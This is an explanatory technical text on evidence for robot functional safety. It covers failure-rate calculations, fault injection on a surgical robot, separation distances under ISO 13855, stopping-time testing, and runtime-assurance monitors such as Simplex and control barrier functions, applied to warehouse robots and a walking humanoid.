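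Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, reproduce figures for an emergency stop from Siemens, their employer. Two standards give these rates of dangerous failure per hour:

| Part of the emergency stop | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the stop button and the check on its signals | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation: the safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
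| Reaction: two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first total amounts to one dangerous failure in 136 million hours. Nobody has observed an emergency stop for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from data on the parts.

A contactor is a heavy-duty switch that wears out with use. Its maker tests a batch by operating them until a tenth have failed. Suppose this takes a million operations, and half of the failures are dangerous because the contacts weld shut. A tenth would then fail dangerously within two million operations, which is roughly one dangerous failure per 20 million operations. At ten operations a day, the contactor would average about 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. For purely electronic parts, engineers start from a failure rate instead of a number of operations.

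Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that automatic checks detect, and in the Siemens example it is at least 99 per cent. The input module compares two signals from the stop button, and other checks monitor whether the contactors switch off properly. Once the system detects a fault, it can stop the machine before anyone needs the emergency stop.

Either contactor can cut the power alone, so the reaction fails only if both fail. The two contactors are alike and share a cabinet, so the IEC 62061 calculation applies a common-cause factor of 10 per cent, which means that a tenth of the dangerous failures disable both at once. In the invented example, that gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the contactors failed independently at the rate above, with a year between checks, both would fail at a rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹² per hour, about one five-hundredth of the common-cause rate.

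Nearly all of the result thus comes from the common-cause factor, which Ding and colleagues describe as a conservative assumption. ISO 13849-1 only requires the design to score at least 65 points on a checklist of precautions against common causes. The two standards give reaction figures that differ fivefold for the same pair of contactors, so the third digit in these rates means very little.

Periodic tests matter for any fault that the automatic checks miss, because it stays hidden until a technician finds it or a demand arrives. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ and a technician tests the part every T hours, the average probability of failure on demand is about

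λT / 2

as long as demands are rare compared with tests. Suppose a part in the warehouse robot's scanner has one hidden failure in a million hours. With weekly tests, a demand would arrive before the technician for about 8 per cent of the faults, and the harm rate would be 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just within the target. With yearly tests the share would be almost 90 per cent, and the harm rate about nine times the target.

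These calculations cover random hardware faults, which occur when parts wear out or break, or when interference disrupts them. A maker can measure how often these faults occur by running many identical parts until some fail. A design mistake is present in every copy from the first day, so it has no comparable lifetime to measure. How often it causes a failure depends on the operational profile.

Redundancy and automatic checks offer little protection against a mistake that both channels share, because their signals will agree. When Huck and colleagues made a scanner's protective zone too narrow in their simulated robot cell, the robot hit the worker, which could happen even with every component working perfectly. Nobody can convert compliance with the standards' rules on design and programming into failures per hour, so the Siemens total includes only the hardware's share of the failure rate.

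The figure also does not apply to every robot. The reaction part has a calculable rate because cutting the power makes an ordinary machine safe, but a walking humanoid would fall over without power.

### Putting faults into a surgical robot

Fault injection can expose design mistakes that do not show up in component data. The tester deliberately causes a fault, for example by changing a value in the software, and observes whether the barrier catches it.

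Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, did this to RAVEN II, an open-source surgical robot for research. Its control software checks whether a command would send too much current to the motors. If so, the software stops sending a regular signal to a separate safety processor. When the signal stops, the processor puts the robot into emergency stop, which engages the brakes.

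The researchers analysed how the robot could become dangerous and derived 45 fault scenarios from this analysis. They then ran 2,146 fault injections while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement. Most injections either had no visible effect or crashed the system before it had fully logged the result.

Of the 45 scenarios, 23 involved wrong inputs from the surgeon's console or errors in the control program. The current check caught nine of these and stopped the robot. Six of the 23 led to unintended movements, collisions or broken cables. In most of the others, the fault had no effect or the robot stopped responding without doing harm.

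The failures revealed several gaps in the protection:

| Injected fault | What happened | Missing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted commands on the USB link to the motors | The arms jumped and cables broke | No hardware check on motor commands, and no monitoring of the link |
| False motor speed while the robot was starting up | An instrument hit the floor of the surgical field | No monitoring of the start-up process |

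RAVEN II's original specification required the safety processor to monitor feedback from the motors and brakes, but the robot was built without this monitoring. A calculation from component data would not have revealed the omission, because no part had broken. The protection was also only partly separate from normal control, because it relied on the control software to detect its own dangerous command and stop signalling.

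The figure of six scenarios out of 23 can't be read as a probability of failure on demand, because Alemzadeh and colleagues chose faults that their analysis had identified as dangerous and didn't weight them by how often they occur in use. They also ran the most destructive injections only a few times, because of the risk of damaging the robot. Fault injection is good evidence that a particular gap exists, but a barrier that passes has only been shown to handle the faults chosen for the test.

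In 17 other scenarios, communication faults left the robot unable to start, stuck or unresponsive. Losing the use of the robot is also a hazard in surgery. The researchers had studied American reports of 536 system errors during robotic operations. In 488 of them, the surgical team had to restart the robot, switch to another technique or postpone the operation.

### What a monitor's log has to record

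Once a barrier is in service, its record provides further evidence. A monitor that decides whether a situation is dangerous can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Some logs record that the monitor was wrong but not which of these mistakes it made.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate how much this omission matters. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. They use conservative Bayesian inference and assume an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor makes at most about one mistake in nine billion decisions.

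As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, the type of log makes no difference. Suppose, however, that it makes one after some 900 billion correct decisions. The assessor wants to know how many more correct decisions it takes to restore 95 per cent confidence in the original claim:

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed | Time for 1,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second |
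|---|---|---|
| That a mistake occurred, but not which kind | About 10 billion | 12 days |
| Which kind occurred, with a stated minimum rate for each kind | About 10 trillion | 32 years |
| Which kind occurred, with a stated minimum only for both kinds together | No number is enough | Never |

Better records can make the assessor's task harder because of the worst case that the assessor's beliefs allow. In that case, a good monitor might make few mistakes, almost all of them false alarms, and miss a danger only once in 10¹⁵ decisions, the minimum in the example. A single missed danger is then strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. If the log does not identify the type of mistake, the assessor can judge it only against the total rate of mistakes, so it is much weaker evidence against the monitor. If the assessor has set no minimum rate for missed dangers, a good monitor might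 never miss one, and in that case a single miss proves that the monitor is not a good one.

The assessor who relies on the less detailed log is therefore too optimistic, even with a method meant to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad recommend working through every possible combination of missed dangers and false alarms, and using the one that gives the lowest confidence. Their figures are illustrative, and the thousandfold difference depends on the minimum rates the assessor chose, so the factor may differ for another monitor.

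The paper also considers an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. In its example, confidence first rises as correct decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run of correct decisions could also come from a poor monitor during a long stretch of easy conditions.

Recording which kind of mistake the monitor made requires investigation as well as a log entry. If the monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so someone has to reconstruct it, usually by simulation. A missed danger that hurts nobody may not prompt an investigation.

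The warehouse owner faces the same problem when counting demands. If the only record is a log of the scanner's own stops, it includes every false alarm but omits every picker the scanner missed. If the scanner missed half of all demands, the log would show no failures, and the demand rate would appear to be half its true value. The owner needs a separate record of when people were in danger, such as overhead camera footage, before using the log to estimate either figure in the multiplication.

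## Measuring whether a robot stops in time

A barrier's probability of failure on demand has to include stops that come too late. Suppose the warehouse scanner misses one picker in 10,000, and in one stop out of 1,000 the wheels slide so far on a wet floor that the robot hits someone. The barrier then fails on about 11 demands in 10,000, and 10 of them are late stops.

Engineers guard against late stops by adding up the longest time each step of a stop can take and calculating how far a person could walk in that time. The barrier must detect people at least that far from the hazard.

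### The steps in a stop

Ding and colleagues set up a cell in which a humanoid robot works behind a light curtain, and divided its response time into six steps:

response time = sensing + input + computation + transmission + reception + mechanical stop

A light curtain is a row of light beams, and sensing time is how long it takes to register a broken beam. An input module then filters the signal so that electrical noise doesn't stop the robot. A safety controller runs its program in a continuous cycle, and computation time is how long it takes to read the signal and determine that the robot must stop. The stop command travels by radio to a computer on the robot, which signals the walking software to halt. The mechanical stop lasts until the robot stands still.

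This response time starts at detection, when someone breaks a beam. If a person has to press a stop button instead, their reaction time adds to the total.

Adding up the longest times is cautious, since all six steps will rarely be slow at once. But the total is an upper limit only if every figure in it is an upper limit and no delay is left out. The time a signal waits to be read is easy to forget. If a controller reads its inputs every 40 milliseconds and the beam breaks just after a reading, the signal can wait up to 40 milliseconds before the controller starts processing it.

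### Turning time into distance

The standard for converting response time into distance is ISO 13855, from the International Organization for Standardization. Ding and colleagues use its older formula:

S = K × T + C

S is the separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between the light curtain and the hazard. K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2 metres a second for a reaching hand or arm. T is the response time from detection.

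C is the extra distance that allows for how far a hand can pass through the curtain before breaking a beam. If the curtain detects anything at least d millimetres thick, C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, and never less than zero. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick, C is 128 millimetres.

For a fixed arm that stops 0.2 seconds after detection, the distance calculated from hand speed is 400 + 128 = 528 millimetres. When this result is over 500, the standard allows the engineer to use walking speed instead, but the distance must still be at least 500. Walking speed gives 448, so the curtain must be at least 500 millimetres from the arm's reach.

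ISO (2024) published the current third edition in November 2024. The formula is now longer, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment:

S = K × T + D + Z

D, which the standard writes with the subscript DS, replaces the old C. Z is an added allowance for factors such as measurement errors and brakes that lose force. An engineer may calculate T or use the longest of ten measurements.

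ISO (2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells, in February 2025, three months after the new ISO 13855. ISO 10218-2 still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, and under its own rules a dated reference means that only that edition applies. A company that builds a robot cell may therefore encounter both formulas.

Both depend on an assumption about people. ISO 13855 doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, or people under 14. If a robot takes one second to stop, someone walking at the standard speed covers 1.6 metres in that time, and someone running at four metres a second covers four. The warehouse owner can forbid running and train the staff. A shopkeeper who uses the same robot among customers can't rely on them not to run, and has no standard distance to use for those who do.

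### When the robot moves too

The formula for a fixed hazard is too short if the robot is coming towards the person. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 therefore adds the distance that the hazard itself travels. If a robot keeps a steady speed v during the control delay and then slows evenly, it travels

v × control delay + v × braking time / 2

For the warehouse robot, the scanner and its electronics take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the brakes take 0.9 seconds to stop the robot. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot covers 0.45 metres before it starts to brake and 0.68 metres while braking. In the same 1.2 seconds, a picker can walk 1.92 metres towards it. The scanner must therefore detect her at a distance of at least 3.05 metres, plus the supplements.

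At half the speed, with the same braking force, the brakes take only 0.45 seconds and the distance falls to about 1.6 metres. Speed and separation monitoring uses this by slowing the robot as a person comes closer and stopping it only if the distance between them becomes too short for the robot's current speed. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes a separate observer system in the cell that monitors the robot and the people.

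The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gave the formula for this kind of monitoring, and ISO 10218-2 has now taken over most of the specification's requirements, with a mandatory annex on the distance. In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, the formula reads

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person moves until the robot has stopped, Sr how far the robot moves before it brakes, and Ss how far it moves while braking. C again allows for reach, and the last two terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, a study of a robot arm with a laser scanner, writes the first three terms as

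(vr + vh) × (sensor time + control time) + (vr / 2 + vh) × stopping time

where vr is the robot's speed towards the person and vh the person's speed towards the robot. With the warehouse figures, this also gives 3.05 metres. The two standards agree here because both describe the same movement, although ISO 10218-2 itself excludes the driving of mobile platforms.

Leaving out a term can make the distance dangerously short. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* omits the braking distance Ss because its framework aims to keep the robot from having to stop. For the warehouse robot, this would shorten the distance by 0.68 metres, which the robot would need for braking if slowing down were not enough.

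A correct separation distance also helps only if the scanner can detect a person that far away. A picker who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead of the robot is inside that distance before any beam can reach her. The robot has to approach such corners slowly enough that one metre is sufficient.

### A humanoid behind a light curtain

Ding and colleagues use a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that walks between two stations beside a conveyor and moves a small cube. Its workspace measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the edge, and the light curtain guards the open side. Someone has to acknowledge each stop before the robot may move again.

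The study labels each figure in its timing budget as specified in a data sheet, configured by the engineers or measured in the cell:

| Step | Longest time, milliseconds | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing by the light curtain | 11 | Specified |
| Input module | 10 | Configured |
| Cycle of the safety controller | 40 | Measured |
| Radio transmission | 39, or 192 at the watchdog limit | Measured, or configured |
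| Reception on the robot | 20 | Measured |
| Mechanical stop | 1,000 | Measured on video |

The labels matter because some figures are more trustworthy than others. The curtain's manufacturer vouches for the 11 milliseconds, but the 1,000 milliseconds, which make up most of the total, are only the longest stop the researchers recorded.

A watchdog is a timer that stops a machine when an expected signal fails to arrive. In this cell, the safety controller sends the robot numbered messages, and each valid message restarts the timer. If 192 milliseconds pass without a valid message, the robot stops by itself. The watchdog works without anyone knowing why the message is late or how late it would have been.

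Ding and colleagues state a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. They describe the watchdog limit as the upper bound on the radio delay, but the sum comes to 1.12 seconds only with the measured 39 milliseconds. With the watchdog limit it is 1.27 seconds, and that is the better figure, since a message may legitimately take up to 192 milliseconds without the robot stopping by itself. The difference adds about 25 centimetres to the separation distance:

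| Assumption about the stop | Response time | Distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|
| Longest measured radio delay | 1.12 s | 1.79 m |
| Radio delay at the watchdog limit | 1.27 s | 2.04 m |
| Longest stop seen after a lost connection, 1.3 s, plus sensing, input and computation | 1.36 s | 2.18 m |

These distances don't include the allowance for reach or the robot's own movement. If the robot were walking towards the curtain at half a metre a second, the 25 centimetres would become 32. The budget also seems to include only one cycle of the safety controller. If a signal can arrive just after one reading and not be picked up until the next, that adds another 40 milliseconds and 6 centimetres.

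Even the shortest distance in the table is longer than the shorter side of the workspace. Ding and colleagues don't give a separation distance for their cell, but the formula would require placing the curtain well away from the robot or keeping the robot far back from the open side. Half a metre was enough for a fixed arm that stops in a fifth of a second.

### What twelve stops prove

The researchers tested the watchdog by breaking the connection in four ways, three times each. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected its antenna, disconnected the wired link behind it, and stopped the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

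For 12 trials without a fall, the zero-failure bound puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of a fall at

1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22

The 12 trials are therefore compatible with a robot that falls in up to 22 per cent of such stops. If three trials with the same method count as little more than one, there are effectively only four independent trials, and the limit rises to 53 per cent.

The robot's position in its stride may matter more than the method of disconnection. Suppose the robot falls only if it is stopped during one particular tenth of its stride. Twelve stops at random moments would all miss that tenth 28 per cent of the time. A tester could reduce that chance by triggering stops at chosen points throughout the stride.

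The longest of the 12 stops took 1.3 seconds, which is also hard to reconcile with the timing budget. Ding and colleagues write that the times match the watchdog limit plus the mechanical stop, but 192 milliseconds plus one second is only 1.19 seconds. The robot may have taken 1.1 seconds to stop, in which case the one second in the budget is not an upper limit. Or the watchdog may have acted late, or the access point may have kept transmitting briefly after someone switched it off. The owner of such a cell would need to know which, because a slow watchdog or a slower robot would require a longer distance.

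A robot can take longer to stop than it did in any of the measurements. If the longest of n stops is used as the limit, the share p of all stops that exceed it can be bounded with the same arithmetic as for failures. With ten measurements, the number that Pilz gives for ISO 13855, we can be 95 per cent confident only that p is no more than 26 per cent. The eleventh stop has a one in eleven chance of being longer than the first ten.

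For most fixed machines this does little harm. Their stopping times differ by a few milliseconds, so any stop longer than the longest of ten will be only slightly longer, and the tolerance the standard allows in T can cover the difference. The G1's mechanical stops, however, took from 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. With such a wide spread, a few measurements are a poor guide to how long the slowest stop might take.

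### What makes timing evidence strong

Evidence about stopping times, like evidence about failures, comes from a finite number of tests. But testers can usually get much stronger evidence about stopping times, mainly because stops are quick to repeat. At one stop a minute, a tester can measure 3,000 stops in 50 hours, and can then be 95 per cent confident that no more than one stop in 1,000 takes longer than the longest one measured.

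The tester can also choose the worst conditions. A fixed arm generally takes longest to stop when it is stretched out, carrying its heaviest load and moving at full speed. If it stops in time under those conditions, it should also stop in time under easier ones, so the tester needn't try every combination. Testers have no known worst case to use for a system that recognises people in camera images.

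ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the standard for robot makers, has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. It also includes safety functions that keep the stopping time or distance below a set limit, for example by restricting the robot's speed when the load is heavy.

A stopping time also carries more information than a pass or a fail. Suppose the warehouse robot's brakes take 0.85 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 seconds, and the limit is 0.9 seconds. The limit is then five standard deviations above the average, and if the times follow a bell curve, about three stops in ten million would exceed it. A tester could make this estimate from a hundred measurements, whereas counting late stops would take millions. But the estimate depends on the bell curve still being accurate at the limit, far from the measured times.

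An engineer can sometimes calculate an upper limit on the software's running time without measuring whole stops. In worst-case execution-time analysis, the engineer examines the program's code and the processor it runs on to find the path through the program that takes longest. If a loop handles at most 1,000 scanner readings and each takes at most 5 microseconds, the loop takes no more than 5 milliseconds.

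The program may also have to wait while the processor does more urgent work. If it needs e milliseconds of processor time, and each more urgent task j takes up to e_j milliseconds and starts again every p_j milliseconds, its longest response time R satisfies

R = e + Σ ⌈R / p_j⌉ × e_j

The brackets mean rounding up. R is on both sides, so the engineer starts with R = e, calculates the right-hand side, substitutes the result for R and repeats until R stops changing. If a safety program needs 8 milliseconds and runs alongside a motor control task that takes 1 millisecond in every 4, the safety program will finish within 11 milliseconds on every run, including runs that never occurred in testing.

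The analysis depends on accurate timing figures for each task, which are hard to obtain on modern processors because the same instruction can take much longer when its data must be fetched from slower memory. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* points out that the functional safety standards require the reaction time to account for hardware faults as well as worst-case execution times. Ding and colleagues measured the delay on the robot's computer rather than deriving a limit from its software. Analysis of code cannot set a limit on the time taken by the mechanical stop, which was by far the longest step in their cell.

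### What makes a tested robot slower

Tests can easily miss rare, very slow stops. If one stop in 1,000 happens on an oily patch and takes 1.5 seconds, a hundred measurements have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The other stops will still follow a bell curve, which makes a stop of more than 0.9 seconds look almost impossible. Statisticians call such rare, extreme values a long tail. The remedy is to look for causes of slow stops, such as oil, slopes or an overloaded cart, and to test with each of them.

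Brakes also wear. If the warehouse robot's braking time grows from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, the distance it needs grows by nearly half a metre, from 3.05 to 3.52. The Z in the new ISO 13855 formula can include a supplement for declining brakes, but the supplement has to be large enough to cover the wear expected before the next inspection. According to slides by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots (2022), the draft revision of ISO 10218 requires a way to test a robot's brakes. The test checks whether the brakes can hold the arm in position, so passing it does not show that the arm still stops as quickly as it did when new.

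A busy network delays messages. Ding and colleagues measured delays of 30 to 39 milliseconds with one robot and one access point. They kept the robot within range of that access point because switching to another would have added to the delay. In a factory with fifty robots on the same radio channel, 39 milliseconds might be an ordinary delay rather than the longest.

The watchdog still limits the danger, but shortening its time limit to reduce the separation distance causes more unnecessary stops. The study has not yet measured how often the robot stops unnecessarily, or how many messages can be lost within the 192 milliseconds before it stops. If the watchdog keeps stopping production, someone may be tempted to raise its limit, and the owner must then move the curtain farther away.

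A software update can slow a stop without changing the code that performs it. If an update gives the processor in the earlier example a new urgent task that takes 3 milliseconds in every 10, the safety program's longest response time rises from 11 to 19 milliseconds, even though the processor still has idle time.

Katz, Timperley and Le Goues (2022), in *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software*, had to deal with such effects when they attached a measuring tool to running robot programs. The tool made a simple Linux command take about 186 times as long. It slowed the autopilot ArduPilot far less, because robot software spends much of its time waiting for other parts of the system, and the extra work fits into the pauses. But ArduPilot aborts if certain events don't occur within fixed periods. Extra load may therefore have no visible effect until it fills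 the pauses, and then cause a missed deadline.

Daniels and Tudor's rule of starting again after every software change is practical for timing tests. A test of 3,000 stops takes about two days, so the owner could repeat it after each update and at each brake inspection.

### When cutting the power is a hazard

The simplest way to stop a fixed arm is to cut its power. Springs then usually press the brakes shut and hold the arm in place. Many faults, such as a broken cable or a dead power supply, also cut the power and so stop the arm. Once stopped, the arm needs neither energy nor a working computer to remain safe. The evidence has to show that the power goes off and that the arm stops in time. The Siemens reference design covers the first part with two contactors of known failure rate.

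The safe state of a walking humanoid is standing still, which requires its sensors, computer, battery and leg motors to keep working together. Ding and colleagues therefore fitted no contactors to their cell. The cell relies instead on a radio link and the manufacturer's balancing software, whose failure rate nobody has established.

Engineers can assess only about a quarter of a second of the 1.27-second timing budget with established methods. The remaining second is spent inside the robot, whose computer isn't designed for safety functions. That computer runs both the balancing software and the program that receives the stop command. If it freezes, the watchdog on the robot may freeze too. This would be a common-cause failure, because the same fault could both make the robot lose its balance and prevent the stop.

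An arm that brakes with more force stops sooner, but a humanoid that halts too abruptly can topple. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the humanoid generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so its minimum stopping time depends on when in the stride the command arrives. This removes one advantage of timing evidence, because the heaviest load and highest speed no longer identify the worst case. Testers have to search for the worst case across strides, loads and floors.

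The stop categories in the standards also fit badly for robots that need power to stay upright. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 cuts it after a controlled stop, and category 2 leaves it on after a controlled stop. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but if the robot needs power to stay upright, its stop looks closer to category 2. This matters because the standards require an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. A humanoid could crouch or sit down before switching off, but that would take longer than stopping upright.

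For a humanoid, the evidence also has to cover the time after the stop, because someone may step into the cell to clear a jam and spend ten minutes beside a robot that is still balancing. If the researchers had watched the G1 for a minute after each of the 12 stops and seen no falls, those 12 minutes would support an upper limit of 15 falls an hour. A much longer test is easy to run, since the robot only has to stand, but it would need to include the bumps, low batteries and sensor faults that might make the robot fall.

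A falling robot can also reach people who would be out of its reach if it stayed upright. ISO 13855 does not apply to protection against gravity falls, so its formula can't be used to calculate a safe distance for this hazard. For now, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting how often the robot has to make such stops, keeping it to walking speeds from which it can recover its balance, and providing physical protection against a fall.

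## Proofs that a monitor keeps the robot safe, and the delays they assume

Once engineers know how long a robot takes to stop, they can work out how late it may start braking. Runtime assurance relies on this calculation. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, drives the robot. A small monitor keeps checking whether a simple fallback, such as full braking, could still prevent harm, and switches to the fallback before it is too late for it to work. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the controller.

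*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a person. A student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, a system on the aircraft detected that it was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The air force had begun installing the system less than two years earlier.

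That system could act regardless of why the aircraft was diving. Similarly, a proof about a robot's monitor doesn't depend on any assumptions about the main controller, so it remains valid when the supplier replaces that controller. But the count of test hours for the whole robot may have to restart from zero after every update. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and a bad one would also make the monitor intervene more often.

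### The Simplex architecture

The idea goes back to Simplex, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed so that factories could change their software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused a proven improvement because the last change to the code had stopped the line. Installing three computers that vote doesn't help, because if one gets the new program, the other two outvote it, and if two get it, they outvote the old program even when the new one is wrong. Under Simplex, the new program stays in control only while the plant remains within stated safety limits. The institute demonstrated this with a computer balancing an upright pendulum, and let the audience put bugs into the software.

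A monitor usually can't tell whether a command is correct, but Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that it only has to determine whether the simple controller could still cope after the machine carried out the command. His example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate main flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft in flight conditions that the older laws can handle.

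The switching rule depends on the difference between admissible and recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit now, and recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable, because no brakes could stop it in time.

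The monitor must therefore switch before the robot leaves the recoverable set. Since it checks only at intervals, it must also allow for how much the robot's state could change before the next check. A common method is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin calculated from how fast the state can change and how long the interval is.

Engineers normally verify the fallback in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead use checks while the system is running, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions with each other, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

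All these guarantees depend on timing. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the monitor and the fallback run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can defeat it. Even when both run as required, a faulty controller in the 1995 design may stay in control for up to twice the longest sampling period after its error becomes detectable. If that period is 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second can travel 30 centimetres before the switch.

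### A proof for one robot and one obstacle

Suppose the warehouse robot has new brakes that slow it by a = 3 metres per second every second. It drives at speed v towards a picker standing still at distance d. The delay τ is the time from the monitor's measurement until the brakes act.

The robot covers vτ during the delay. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The distance left over is

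h = d − vτ − v²/(2a)

The robot can still stop in time as long as h is at least zero, so the monitor has to switch to braking before h falls below zero.

At 1.5 metres a second, the robot needs 0.375 metres to brake. With a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act, it needs 0.675 metres to stop, and with a delay of 0.5 seconds, it needs 1.125 metres. If engineers prove the monitor safe for a delay of 0.2 seconds and the real delay is 0.5, the distance they allow would be 0.45 metres too short, even though the proof contains no mathematical error. The robot would hit the picker at full speed, because it travels 0.75 metres before the brakes act.

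### Control barrier functions

The function h is a simple example of a control barrier function, whose value the controller must keep non-negative. It does so by choosing commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. The condition implies that

h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt)

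The right-hand side never becomes negative if h(0) isn't, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

If the brakes act at once, the warehouse robot's function is h = d − v²/(2a). For an acceleration u, its rate of change is

dh/dt = −v − vu/a

Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ a × (αh/v − 1)

With α at 3 per second and the robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, the limit works out as follows:

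| Distance to spare, h | What the controller may do |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Hold its speed |
| 0.25 m | Slow down by at least 1.5 m/s every second |
| 0 | Brake fully, at 3 m/s every second |

A safety filter is a program that checks each command against the limit and changes the command only as much as necessary. It therefore intervenes gradually, whereas a plain Simplex monitor does not intervene until it has to switch away from the main controller.

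This argument assumes that the filter works continuously, but a computer checks only at intervals. If the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, h falls by about 2 metres per second. If the computer checks every 0.05 seconds, h can fall by 10 centimetres between checks, so the filter needs a margin of at least that much.

By the time a delayed command takes effect, the robot is closer to the picker, so the filter must calculate h for the state the robot will be in then. At constant speed, the distance will have shrunk to d − vτ, which gives the formula with τ again. If earlier commands make the robot speed up during the delay, it needs even more room.

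The brakes also have to be strong enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose an engineer wants the robot to stay 30 centimetres away from people and chooses h = d − 0.3. At 31 centimetres and 1.5 metres a second, h is still positive, but the robot would have to stop within one centimetre, which takes more than 30 times the deceleration its brakes can provide. With h = d − v²/(2a), full braking keeps h constant, so a suitable command always exists. But if a wet floor reduces the deceleration from 3 to 2 metres per second squared, a robot that starts to brake from 1.5 metres a second when h is zero will reach the picker at almost 0.9 metres a second.

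A suitable function is much harder to find for robots with many joints. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules of this kind consider only one control period ahead. Their guarantees are no better than the function they use, and a restrictive function makes the rules more conservative than necessary.

### What Safe-ROS proved

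In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) applied formal verification to a monitor on a real robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini intended for inspecting nuclear sites. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that passes messages between the parts of a robot's program. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and the separate monitor must stop it immediately if an obstacle comes within five centimetres. When the monitor sends a stop signal, an override program between the navigation software and the wheels replaces every driving command with a speed of zero.

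| Method | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Model checking, which explores every possible run of a program | Whenever the monitor believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped |
| Mathematical proof, in the language Dafny | A model of the override program sends zero speed after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged |
| Simulation | A trip past three inspection points in a nuclear store, on which the monitor stopped the robot repeatedly |
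| Laboratory | A room with cones and barrels, some of which the researchers moved into the robot's way; it stopped every time |

The first result would hold even if the robot's wheels kept turning, because a belief here is an entry in the monitor's memory, and the monitor itself adds the entry "stopped" just after it sends the stop command. "Eventually" also sets no time limit, because the model checker can't express one. With the braking and the 0.2-second delay from the warehouse example, the robot can stop within five centimetres only if it is moving slower than about 0.2 metres a second. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, it could go no faster than 0.1 metres a second.

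The Dafny proof covers a simplified model, not the Python program that runs on the robot, and the two may respond differently to a broken connection. According to the paper, the override program lets the robot drive again once no new stop signals arrive, so a broken connection could set a stopped robot moving. The watchdog in Ding and colleagues' cell would stop the robot instead. In the Dafny model, a stop request stays in force until a message cancels it, so the proof doesn't cover a restart caused by a broken connection.

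Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees leave out errors in perception, delayed messages and uncertainty about how the wheels respond. They also acknowledge that the monitor isn't yet independent of the navigation software, because both use the same laser scanner and computer, and that stopping may not be safe if the robot halts next to a hazard. They don't report how many laboratory trials they ran, so nobody can calculate a failure bound from those trials. They plan fault injection and statistical tests.

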